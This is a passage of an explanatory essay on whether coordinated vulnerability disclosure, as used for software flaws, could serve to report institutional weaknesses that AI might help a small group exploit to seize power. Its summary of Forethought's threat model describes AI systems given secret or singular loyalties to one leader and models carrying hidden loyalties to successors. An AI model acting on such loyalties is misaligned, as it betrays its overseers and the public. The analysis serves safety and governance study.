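# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a model for reporting institutional weaknesses to AI-enabled seizure of power

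## What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and why apply it to institutions?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way to handle a newly found software flaw. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, then publishes the details once a fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed. If all goes well, users get a fix before most attackers learn about the flaw.

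Like software, a constitution, a military chain of command or a company's charter can contain a gap that lets someone gain power its designers meant to deny them. Some researchers fear that advanced AI will help a small group find and use such gaps to take control of a state outside the normal checks. Anyone who finds such a gap has to decide whom to tell and when. Software security researchers have decades of experience with that decision, but it is unclear how much of that experience applies to institutions.

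### One flaw, from report to advisory

curl is a free program and code library for moving data across the internet, and many applications have it built in. On 11 August 2025 its developers received a report from Big Sleep, a bug-hunting AI project that Google DeepMind runs with Google's security research team, Project Zero. The report concerned cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores on a visitor's machine. A site with an encrypted connection can mark a cookie as secure, and after that an unencrypted site of the same name should not be able to overwrite it. According to curl's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), the public notice of the flaw, curl could read past the end of a block of memory while comparing the two cookies. It would then either crash or, depending on what happened to sit in the neighbouring memory, let the overwrite through. An attacker needed control of the unencrypted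 site, or a position in the middle of the connection, and could not choose what the memory contained. The developers rated the severity low.

Big Sleep was the finder here, the person, team or AI system that discovers a weakness. The curl project was the owner, meaning whoever has the power to fix it, which in software is normally the vendor. What happens between the two follows a fairly settled order. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides it into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports since 1988.)

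Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a private report reaches a handful of trusted people. One of them replies so the finder knows a human has read it. The team then investigates and either accepts the report or rejects it with an explanation, a step known as triage. If the team accepts the report and handles the flaw privately, it writes the fix in a branch of the code that only it and the finder can see. It also drafts a public advisory and gives the flaw a number in CVE, a shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities. At most seven days before release, it warns the groups that package curl into operating systems so they can prepare their own updates.

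In the cookie case, the developer Daniel Stenberg wrote the fix, the packagers learned of the flaw on 5 September, and the project released the corrected version and the advisory together on 10 September. The embargo, the period in which a reported weakness is kept from the public, lasted 30 days from report to release. Big Sleep's deadline is 90 days, so curl released the fix 60 days early.

The same flaw would be handled differently today. curl's developers now ask finders to report flaws of low or medium severity in the project's public issue tracker, where anyone can help fix them, and handle privately only those they rate high or critical. They apparently no longer think secrecy is worth the trouble for small flaws.

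Users may still be vulnerable after a vendor releases a patch. Tim Willis (2025) of Project Zero points out that when one company supplies a component to another, the second company may receive a patch but delay passing it on. Users are protected only once they install the update. CERT/CC therefore treats the deployer, who has to install the fix, as a separate role from the vendor, who writes it.

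The finder and owner of the cookie flaw could talk directly. Often that isn't possible, and a coordinator may step in, a third party that passes reports between finders and owners and settles the timing. When CERT/CC, one such coordinator, accepts a case, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish after an embargo of typically 45 days. This does not always work. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher, Johnny Yu, found a way around the login check in a product of the security company Delinea. From 12 February he tried to reach the company, including through CERT/CC, without success. On 12 April he published the technical details with working attack code. By 14 April Delinea had released patches for all the versions it sells.

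### How the deadline came about

Yu's case illustrates the dispute that led to CVD. Supporters of full disclosure wanted finders to publish everything immediately, so that users could protect themselves and vendors had no excuse for delay. Their opponents wanted finders to keep quiet until the vendor had a fix, and called this "responsible disclosure". Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) conceded that each side believed its approach was best for users.

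CERT/CC had chosen a position between them ten years earlier. In a message to a security mailing list, CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could move the date if attackers were already exploiting the flaw, if the flaw was especially serious or trivial, or if fixing it required changing an established standard.

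CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends its rule against both immediate publication and silence. It argues against immediate publication because 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organization, and announcing a flaw nobody is yet exploiting may not serve public safety. It argues against silence because other people routinely discover the same flaws. If they see no responsible channel, they tend to publish on their own to force the vendor to act, frequently with working attack code. On this view, a coordinator cannot keep a flaw secret permanently even if it wants to, and can only choose whether publication is orderly.

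The word "coordinated" came from Microsoft. In July 2010, the company's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* dropped the older term, "responsible disclosure", because the continuing argument over it was getting in the way of cooperation. The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi welcomed the change, telling Computerworld in *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* that the old name was loaded because it implied that anyone who departed from Microsoft's definition was irresponsible. The substance changed little. Microsoft still wanted finders to report privately, to the vendor or through a coordinator, and to withhold the details until the vendor had had an opportunity to offer a tested fix. It made an exception for attacks already under way and did not specify a number of days. Microsoft argued for waiting because, over the previous ten years, it had seen the probability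 of exploitation rise significantly once details became public.

Finders with leverage over vendors set the length of the deadline. Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they do so in time, withholds the details for another 30 days so that users can install the patch. Since July 2025 it has also named the vendor and product about a week after each report, without giving technical details. Its public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, gives some idea of how well the deadline works. Most of the fixes listed there in early November 2026 had taken between a few days and 90 days, and the slowest had taken 101. Six reports had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them for Google's own Android and Pixel products.

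AI is now shortening the deadlines. By 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic had used its Claude models to find and report 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of them. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90-day deadline to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. If an owner does not respond within 15 days, the company aims to take the finding to an outside coordinator.

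### How AI could help a small group take power

The worry about institutions has a separate origin. Its fullest statement is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organization Forethought. They start from the observation that even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy. These people's ability to refuse has always limited what one leader can do. AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could remove that limit. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought such systems were far beyond existing AI but could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

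They name three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and their makers build them to obey the head of the institution above all else, that person no longer has to persuade anybody. The second is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could order the company's AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, some of which would eventually run military equipment. The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have far stronger AI than anyone else, because few organizations can afford to build it and those that can restrict it internally.

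Given this list, the likely perpetrators are people who already hold high office or control the technology. Forethought points to leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Established democracies are also at risk.

Much of the report deals with armed force, such as robot soldiers with a flawed or hacked command structure. Forethought gives little space to the part that matters most for disclosure. The report says exclusive access could strengthen ordinary coups and the slow dismantling of checks and balances by helping with strategy, propaganda and "identifying legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards". It later describes how a leader might use AI to exploit legal loopholes and concentrate power. It also notes that governments often leave some legal powers partly unused for lack of staff, and that cheap AI labour would remove this restraint without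 any change in the law.

Forethought offers one reason to look for such gaps early. Many people who might seize power are probably opportunists, who would act on a clear opening but would not work for years to create one. If so, closing openings in advance could prevent a large share of attempts, even though a determined leader might manage to undo the repairs. Forethought acknowledges that this is a guess about motives. The same reasoning leads software companies to patch flaws that nobody has attacked yet.

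### Loopholes as vulnerabilities

Forethought applies the word "vulnerabilities" to laws without defending the usage, but the security expert Bruce Schneier defends it at length in *Everything Is Hackable*. He defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted. This definition doesn't require a computer. The tax code, for example, is a set of rules that turns facts about a person's income into an amount owed. People call its vulnerabilities loopholes and its exploits tax avoidance strategies. The filibuster, the practice of blocking a measure with prolonged speech, began as a hack by the Roman senator Cato the Younger in 60 BCE. The rules need not be written down, since Schneier counts norms among them in *New Book*, his 2022 announcement of *A Hacker's Mind*.

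A reader of that announcement objected that a loophole that survives an audit or a trial is part of the rules, and that the accountant who found it understood the rules better than the people who wrote them. Schneier agreed and replied that hackers likewise understand code better than its developers do.

Schneier thinks the difficulty lies in patching. Some rule-makers do it easily. Formula One banned six-wheeled cars in 1983, a few years after a team introduced one, and airlines have changed their frequent-flier programmes to make mileage runs less rewarding. But a tax loophole can stay open for years, and a legislative hack can become so entrenched that removing it is politically impossible. Schneier wants society's laws to be as patchable as phones and computers. He also thinks some hacks should survive because they are how systems adapt, so a society needs some way to judge a hack before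 patching it, a task software vendors seldom face.

AI makes the slowness more dangerous. Schneier argues in *The Big Idea* that the existing ways of dealing with loopholes date from a time when only humans searched for them, and that they could not cope with an AI that found dozens or hundreds at once in the financial system. This was a forecast, but AI is already finding large numbers of flaws in software, as Anthropic's count of reported and patched flaws shows.

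### The finder's dilemma

Suppose a legal scholar using an AI model to study a country's emergency laws notices that two provisions, read together, free the executive from a check that everyone believed was in place. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the whole of coordinated vulnerability disclosure as asking "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?" until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. The scholar faces the same questions, but the available answers are worse.

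She could stay silent, which CERT/CC considers a perfectly reasonable choice for many software flaws. A gap that has gone unnoticed for a century might go unnoticed for another. But silence protects the country only until someone else finds the gap, and the people on Forethought's list of likely perpetrators are also the most likely to have the best AI for finding it.

Someone who finds a weakness could report it privately. In software, the report goes to the vendor, who rarely wants customers attacked. For an institutional weakness, the natural recipient might be a minister, a general or a chief executive, and some of them are also among the people who might exploit it to seize power.

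Or she could publish. That would alert legislators, courts and journalists, and might create the pressure needed to get a repair made. It would also inform anyone looking for an opening, and if the repair takes years, the opening will be public the whole time.

CVD lets people who find software flaws avoid committing to any one of these, by telling the owner, keeping quiet for a while and then publishing on a known date. The idea of doing the same for institutions has to be pieced together from several sources. Schneier supplies the vocabulary and wants faster patches, but his essays set out no procedure for reporting a loophole. Forethought describes the threat. Its summary of countermeasures includes rules for AI systems, audits for secret loyalties and stronger oversight of AI companies, but no channel through which an outsider could report a constitutional weakness. Anthropic's *Reporting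 structure for vulnerabilities* does extend CVD beyond ordinary software, proposing that AI developers tell one another about the serious risks they discover and how to reduce them. But it concerns flaws in AI models, and the developers who would receive the reports can change those models themselves.

Whether coordinated disclosure would work for institutions depends on conditions that people who find software flaws can mostly take for granted. Others need to be able to check the report. The flaw needs an owner who can fix it and who is willing or under pressure to act. The fix needs to arrive before somebody else finds the flaw, and publication needs to help defenders more than attackers.

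## What makes disclosure work for software?

CERT/CC and Project Zero set deadlines because they expect a vendor, left alone, to fix a flaw later than its users would like. The vendor has a financial reason to delay, because its engineers have to leave other work to write and test a patch, while an attack mostly harms its customers.

### Why a deadline moves a vendor

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model this mismatch in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A social planner, representing a public-interest body like CERT/CC, sets the length of the embargo, T, during which a flaw is kept secret. The vendor then chooses the day, t, to release a patch. A later patch lowers the vendor's cost, C(t), because hurrying is expensive. It also raises users' expected loss, L(t, T), because attackers may find the flaw independently during the embargo and will certainly know about it once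 the planner publishes.

The vendor picks the t that minimises

C(t) + λ × L(t, T)

where λ is the fraction of the users' loss that comes back to the vendor, for instance as lost sales or a damaged reputation. The planner wants to minimise C(t) + L(t, T), which counts the whole loss. As long as λ is below 1, the vendor patches later than the planner would like. The planner can't write the patch or order anyone to hurry. All it controls is T.

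Some invented numbers show how T changes the vendor's incentive to patch. Suppose users lose $1 million for every day that attackers know about an unpatched flaw, the vendor bears a tenth of that, and there is a 5% chance that attackers know during the embargo. Each day of delay then costs users $50,000 on average and the vendor $5,000. If keeping its engineers on other work is worth $20,000 a day, the vendor will put off the patch, even though its users lose more than it gains. Once the flaw is public, each day without a patch costs the vendor $100,000, so a vendor that knows publication is coming has a reason to finish the patch first.

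With the same numbers, the planner should set an embargo roughly as long as a vendor in a hurry needs to write a patch. Suppose the vendor needs at least 30 days. If the finder publishes immediately, users are exposed for all 30 days and lose $30 million. With a 30-day embargo, they lose $1.5 million on average. If there is no deadline and the vendor takes a year to release the patch, they lose about $18 million. Arora and colleagues similarly find, in general terms, that the planner should shorten the embargo to make the vendor work faster, and that the vendor will sometimes release its patch on the day the embargo ends. They also find that extra time does not always produce a better patch.

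In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that making a flaw public made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release an outstanding patch at any given moment. They measured how long vendors took to release patches, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that kept its own database of flaws, and allowed for factors such as the flaw's severity and the type of vendor. Open-source projects were quicker than other vendors, and severe flaws got patches sooner.

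This estimate covers what happens after publication. A deadline is supposed to work before then, through the threat of publication, so the estimate supports deadlines only indirectly. Project Zero's tracker, where most fixes arrive within 90 days, is more direct evidence, but it has no comparison group of vendors who faced no deadline.

The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalysed data from the same research group, found the opposite in its simplest comparison, with vendors patching privately reported flaws sooner than public ones. This is probably because finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concluded that private reporting lengthened patch times by 35%, or 63% in a later version. Those figures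 deserve little weight because the models fit the data poorly, and the post shows a positive coefficient for private reporting, which in this type of model ordinarily means a faster patch. The selection problem is still real, and it would affect any attempt to judge a deadline by comparing raw patch times.

### How soon will somebody else find it?

The example assumed a 5% chance that attackers knew about the flaw during the embargo. If the chance were 80%, users would lose $24 million under a 30-day embargo and $30 million under immediate publication, so secrecy would save only a fifth of the loss. Users who haven't been told about the flaw also can't protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the vulnerable feature. The case for secrecy depends heavily on how likely rediscovery is, meaning that a second party independently finds a weakness someone already knows about.

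Researchers tried to measure rediscovery in 2017, before AI systems were finding flaws in large numbers. Their estimates are now out of date, but the standard disclosure deadlines were set under the conditions those estimates describe.

The lower estimate is from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report by the research organization RAND. A zero-day is a flaw its vendor does not yet know about. RAND obtained about 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of such flaws, from a private group it called BUSBY. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of someone else discovering one of these flaws was 5.7% within a year and under 1% within 90 days, and that the average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public. Lawfare cautions that the collection was small and may have been unusual.

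*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports higher rates of rediscovery. Of 2,679 mostly serious flaws in the records of four software projects, 12.7% had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 21.9% for Google's Android, 14% for the Firefox browser and 10.8% for Chrome, but only 3.5% (two of 57 flaws) for the encryption library OpenSSL. For Android and Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

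Herr and colleagues corrected these figures from an earlier version by removing duplicates that came from Google's automated testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. This lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each. The remaining errors probably make the rates too low. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, and criminals never do. Projects also keep imperfect records. For example, Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL for years, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta.

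The two estimates differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. Herr and Ablon (2017) warn in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the chosen interval can change the percentage considerably. In RAND's data, the rate was under 1% over 90 days, but 40% of the flaws became public over the whole life of the collection. The flaws were also of different kinds. BUSBY's were ones that a skilled group had kept for its own use, while Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people were searching at once, often for a reward. Easier flaws probably attract more duplicates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finders, saw duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and for more than 25% of those in the next two tiers.

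When a US government agency discovers a flaw, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for spying and law enforcement. If RAND's rediscovery rate applies to the government's flaws, keeping one secret for a few months exposes the public to little extra risk, but if Android's rate applies, outsiders will have found about one in seven within a month. A finder also needs to know the rediscovery rate when deciding how long an embargo to offer.

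### The five conditions

Coordinated disclosure fails in a different way when each of its five conditions is missing, and the model helps to show how.

Others have to be able to check the report. In the model, the vendor knows that the flaw is real and roughly what an attack would cost. Finders of software flaws can usually show that a flaw is real by sending code that triggers it, which the vendor can run. Without such a check, a system's owner can dismiss a true report as a mistake and will waste time on false ones. The threat to publish also loses its force, because the owner can deny that the flaw exists.

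Coordinated disclosure requires an owner who can fix the flaw. The model assumes a single vendor who chooses when to release the patch. When a flaw has no single owner, nobody decides when to fix it, so the publication deadline puts pressure on no one. Once the deadline passes, the public learns about a danger that will persist.

The fix also has to arrive before attackers find the flaw themselves. Otherwise, the embargo mainly keeps users uninformed while those attackers exploit it. The acceptable repair time depends on how quickly others are likely to find the flaw, so a year might be tolerable for a flaw like BUSBY's but reckless for one in Android.

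The owner also has to be willing to make the fix, or under pressure to, which is what λ measures. Vendors have some reason to care about their customers' losses, since customers can complain or leave, and the jump in patching after publication suggests that the pressure is considerable. If λ were zero, publication would not hurt the owner, so a deadline would not bring the patch forward and publishing would only expose the users.

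Finally, publication has to help defenders more than attackers. In software it often does, because users can install the patch or disable a feature, and other developers can look for the same mistake in their own code. The legal scholar Peter Swire has modelled when this holds. If users can do nothing with the information, publication mostly helps attackers. The deadline then puts less pressure on the owner, who may doubt that a responsible finder would publish something that hurts the public.

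### More reports than patches

In 2026 AI put these conditions under strain in software itself. That April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that within weeks the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic thought that progress on security, which had depended on how fast people could find flaws, now depended on how fast they could verify, report and patch them.

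Anthropic's public dashboard tracks reports of flaws in open-source software. Anthropic counts a flaw as "disclosed" once it has told the project's maintainers, whether or not the public knows.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

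In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within their 90-day window, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had too much to do. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports, and several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity. Some asked it to send findings more slowly so they had time to design patches.

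Disclosure windows that are still open explain fewer of the missing patches as time passes. All the reports in the May count were at least five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those early reports, more than 900 of them would still have had no patch, minus any that Anthropic later withdrew or removed as duplicates. Anthropic may have missed some patches, but capacity looks like the main problem. Open-source patches usually depend on volunteers, and companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's own code and can suggest fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

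Findings also wait before they are reported. In November Anthropic listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by that route. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings directly, without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers asked for this. Some of the remaining confirmed flaws don't need a report because they are already known, but Anthropic acknowledges a backlog. The 90-day clock starts only when the maintainer gets the report, and someone else can rediscover the flaw before then.

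Critics doubt Anthropic's figures. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost nothing. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck went through the records about five months after the project began. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reported finding 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. He also found that Claude rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Among the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

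Some of this has an innocent explanation. Before Anthropic publishes the details of a finding, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a code computed from those details, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody altered the finding in between. The fingerprint can't show whether an unpublished flaw is real, so for now outsiders have to take Anthropic's word, as they would under any embargo. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its "true positive rate", 94.2% in November, counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, since a reviewer can confirm a bug that a maintainer has good reason to leave alone.

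The page also supports the critics in one respect. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another. The developers of curl had a similar experience. According to Garrity, they received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability. Five reports are too few to contradict a rate based on thousands, but they do show that mistakes create work for maintainers, who have to investigate every report to learn which ones matter.

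### Is 90 days now too long?

While maintainers were asking for more time, others in the field argued that they already had too much. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's view that AI has made the four assumptions behind a 90-day deadline false. Those assumptions are that the finder is probably alone, that anyone else who finds the flaw will be slow to use it, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

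Part of his evidence is a flaw he reported in late April 2026 that let customers buy goods from a website without paying. The company replied that it had first heard of it in March and that he was the eleventh person to report it. If ten honest people found it in about six weeks, he reasons, some dishonest ones probably did too. He also turned a patch for the web framework React into a working exploit in 30 minutes, with AI doing most of the work, though the exploit could only crash the software.

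Anand's last example is Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. On 7 May Hyunwoo Kim, who found them, agreed on a five-day embargo with the organizations that distribute Linux. Within hours, an unrelated person published details of how to exploit one of the flaws. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft saw limited attacks within a day.

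These cases only partly support his argument. The payment flaw was easy to find and exploit, and flaws of that kind attracted many duplicate reports even before AI. Dirty Frag is weaker evidence of rediscovery than it looks, because Kim had already submitted patches in public, where anyone could study them. The 30-minute exploit shows a risk that begins once a patch is released, which a shorter embargo would not reduce. Users would have to install patches faster. None of these cases gives a new rediscovery rate to compare with the 2017 estimates. Garrity comes a little closer to providing one. He found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, and he expects more as the backlog ages.

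Still, the move to shorter deadlines seems right. If many people run similar AI systems over the same code, they will tend to find the same flaws, and in the model a higher chance of rediscovery makes each extra day of secrecy worth less. Some open-source developers already work to shorter limits. The mailing lists they use to coordinate fixes allow embargoes of at most 14 days, as Dahlman (2026) noted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, part of an April discussion among them. From January 2027, Anthropic will also shorten its limit for serious flaws to 30 days. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos. But 30 days may be less generous than this suggests, because only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then had patches, and the average presumably leaves out the rest.

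A deadline speeds up an owner who has been putting off a fix, but it does little for a volunteer who is already working through a long list of reports. In the volunteer's case, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 may only make an unpatched flaw public sooner. AI has made rediscovery more likely and has probably slowed many fixes by flooding maintainers with reports, and no deadline can solve both problems.

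The remaining option is to make fixing faster. In an article whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway calls for governments and vendors to coordinate patching on a large scale and invest in automated repair. Some maintainers ask for less. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, agrees with another developer that anyone who uses AI to find a flaw and then goes public should at least use it to write a possible patch.

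## Can an institutional weakness be reported like a bug, and can AI find one?

A vendor can usually check a bug report by running the finder's code, but there is no test copy of a constitution on which to check a legal gap. Whether the gap is real may depend on how a court would rule, and many courts will not say in advance. The US Supreme Court and Australia's High Court decide only actual disputes, so a scholar who thinks two emergency provisions free the executive from a check cannot ask either court to confirm it. Canada's Supreme Court does answer hypothetical questions, but only when a government refers them. A weakness in a custom is even harder to confirm, because it depends on how officials, soldiers and voters would behave if somebody broke the custom.

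### Four kinds of weakness

The easiest weaknesses to check are textual gaps, where a rule fails to forbid something its drafters would have wanted to forbid. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, a 1984 US law, a drug company could delay approval of a generic copy for 30 months by suing its maker for patent infringement. The act did not limit a company to one such delay, so some companies obtained several. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) traces the repair to a 2003 law that allows only one delay per generic application. Anyone who read the original act closely could have found the gap without a court's help.

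Rules can conflict even when each works on its own. Australia's constitution bars foreign citizens from parliament, but other countries decide who their citizens are. In 2017 the deputy prime minister lost his seat because another country's law counted him as a citizen. To check for such a conflict, a reader has to know both sets of rules and sometimes a fact about a particular person.

Some institutions rely on unwritten norms. For more than 140 years after George Washington stepped down, no US president served more than two terms, though the constitution set no limit. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944, and the states ratified a written limit in 1951. A finder in 1930 could have shown that the constitution allowed a third term, but not that any president would try for one or that voters would allow it.

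Concentrated command exists where one person can give an order that nobody else has to approve. During Richard Nixon's last days in office in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out a nuclear launch order from the president, although such an order needed neither man's approval. Schlesinger was improvising a mitigation, a measure that lowers the danger from a weakness without removing it. An organization chart can show this kind of weakness, but not whether subordinates would obey the order. If AI systems built to obey one leader replaced those subordinates, as Forethought fears, there would be less doubt that the order would be carried out.

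### Legal zero-days

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, apply the software term "zero-day" to law. They work for Good Ancestors, an Australian organization, and the UK AI Security Institute helped fund their research. Under their definition, a legal zero-day has to meet five criteria:

1. It is a new discovery about how a law works, or about how several laws interact.
2. It takes effect immediately, without litigation, a long legal process or anyone's discretionary decision.
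3. It comes from outside the legal system. Disruptive legislation and executive actions do not count.
4. It significantly disrupts government, regulation or some other function of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to put right, and officials cannot fix it with a simple administrative correction.

Sadler and Sherburn think such discoveries are more common than they first expected. In 2013, for instance, New Zealand learned that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated many appointments. Their main example is the Australian one.

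### Australia's dual-citizenship crisis

Section 44(i) of the Australian constitution has barred citizens of a foreign power from sitting in the federal parliament since 1901. Many countries automatically give citizenship to people born there or to the children of their citizens, so an Australian politician can be a foreign citizen without knowing it.

In June 2017 John Cameron, a barrister in Perth, asked New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs to search its register of citizens for two Australian senators. Derryn Hinch had renounced his New Zealand citizenship, but Scott Ludlam, of the Greens, had not. On 7 July Cameron informed the clerk of the Senate and then Ludlam, who resigned a week later. Ludlam (2017), in *Resignation of Senator Scott Ludlam*, wrote that he did not want a lengthy legal dispute when the constitution was "so clear".

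Cameron had in effect made a private report with proof, which Ludlam could verify by asking New Zealand the same question.

The same problem then affected politicians Cameron had not looked up. Larissa Waters, another Greens senator, checked her own status, found that she was a Canadian citizen and resigned on 18 July. By early September parliament had referred the cases of seven politicians to the High Court, including that of Barnaby Joyce, the deputy prime minister, who was a New Zealander by descent.

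Here the law was less clear. The attorney-general argued that five of the seven politicians should escape disqualification because they had not known they were foreign citizens. On 27 October 2017, in *Re Canavan*, all seven judges of the High Court of Australia agreed that section 44(i) makes no exception for such people. They disqualified five of the politicians, including Joyce, and cleared the other two. According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the court read the section literally because elections need clear rules about who may stand.

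The government lost its lower-house majority when Joyce left and another government member, John Alexander, resigned. It regained the majority in December, when both men won their seats back at by-elections. Parliament also made all its members declare their citizenship details, and the registers it published that month revealed more cases. In May 2018 the court disqualified Senator Katy Gallagher. Four lower-house members in a similar position then resigned, and all four won their seats back on 28 July.

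Fifteen politicians lost or gave up their seats. Recounts of the 2016 ballots filled the eight Senate vacancies, and by-elections filled the seven in the lower house. Section 44 stayed as it was. The parliamentary report *Excluded* (Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters, 2018) recommended a referendum to repeal the section or let parliament change its rules by ordinary law. The Australian Government (2024) replied six years later that too much time had passed for a substantive response. The declarations are a mitigation. They make it more likely that an ineligible member will be found early, but the section can still disqualify someone who didn't know they were a foreign citizen.

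Sadler and Sherburn say the crisis meets all five of their criteria, but it fits the first two only loosely. The flaw was already known in 1990, when another barrister threatened to take dual citizens in parliament to court and at least nine members renounced a foreign citizenship. Two years later the High Court ruled that dual citizens must take reasonable steps to renounce before they stand. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, quoted Hinch as saying that a public petition against Ludlam had existed three years before Ludlam resigned. Cameron discovered only a fact about one senator. He also alleged, in The New Daily's *‘Unspoken agreement’* (2017), that the major parties had tacitly agreed not to expose each other's ineligible members. If he was right, that agreement had kept the conflict between the rules from causing trouble until an outsider looked.

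The effect also sometimes involved litigation. Ludlam and Waters resigned quickly, but Joyce stayed in office until the court ruled, more than ten weeks after he announced the problem. Sadler and Sherburn say the crisis lasted about 18 months, although the last by-elections took place just over a year after Cameron's report.

### Does the definition cover seizures of power?

Sadler and Sherburn worry that an AI system, or someone misusing one, could collect legal flaws and use them to invalidate AI safety laws or tie up regulators at a critical moment. They were not writing about coups, and leaving out executive actions makes sense for their purpose.

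This is a large omission for seizures of power. In 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress with the army's support. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, whose members voted within hours to end martial law. Both were executive actions. Many of the people on Forethought's list of likely perpetrators already hold office, and they would probably also use their offices to seize power.

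The second criterion excludes a gap in an emergency law that only a president could use, because nothing happens until the president makes a discretionary decision to act. This would be true even if the third criterion could be read more narrowly, as a rule about where the discovery comes from, so that a gap found by a scholar would meet it. The definition therefore probably leaves out most seizures of power that depend on a legal gap. It does cover flaws that remove the members of a body that might otherwise resist, or invalidate their appointments.

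This difference affects whether an embargo is useful. In Australia the report caused the disruption, since a senator who had seen the register entry could hardly remain in parliament. An embargo would only have kept an ineligible person there longer. A gap that has no effect until a leader uses it is more like a software flaw, and a temporary embargo could give someone time to close it.

### Testing models with sabotaged laws

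Sadler and Sherburn also tested whether AI models can find legal flaws. To avoid searching for real ones, they had volunteer lawyers write flaws into the text of existing laws. Each lawyer chose a law in their own field and altered a clause on which much of the rest depended, so that the change looked harmless but defeated the law's purpose. For one of these puzzles, a lawyer narrowed a few technical definitions. The new definitions still fitted the ordinary meaning of the words, but a reader who traced them through the act would find that it no longer prohibited conduct most people would expect to be illegal. The puzzles typically took three to ten hours each to make and covered subjects including food safety, data privacy, copyright and citizenship.

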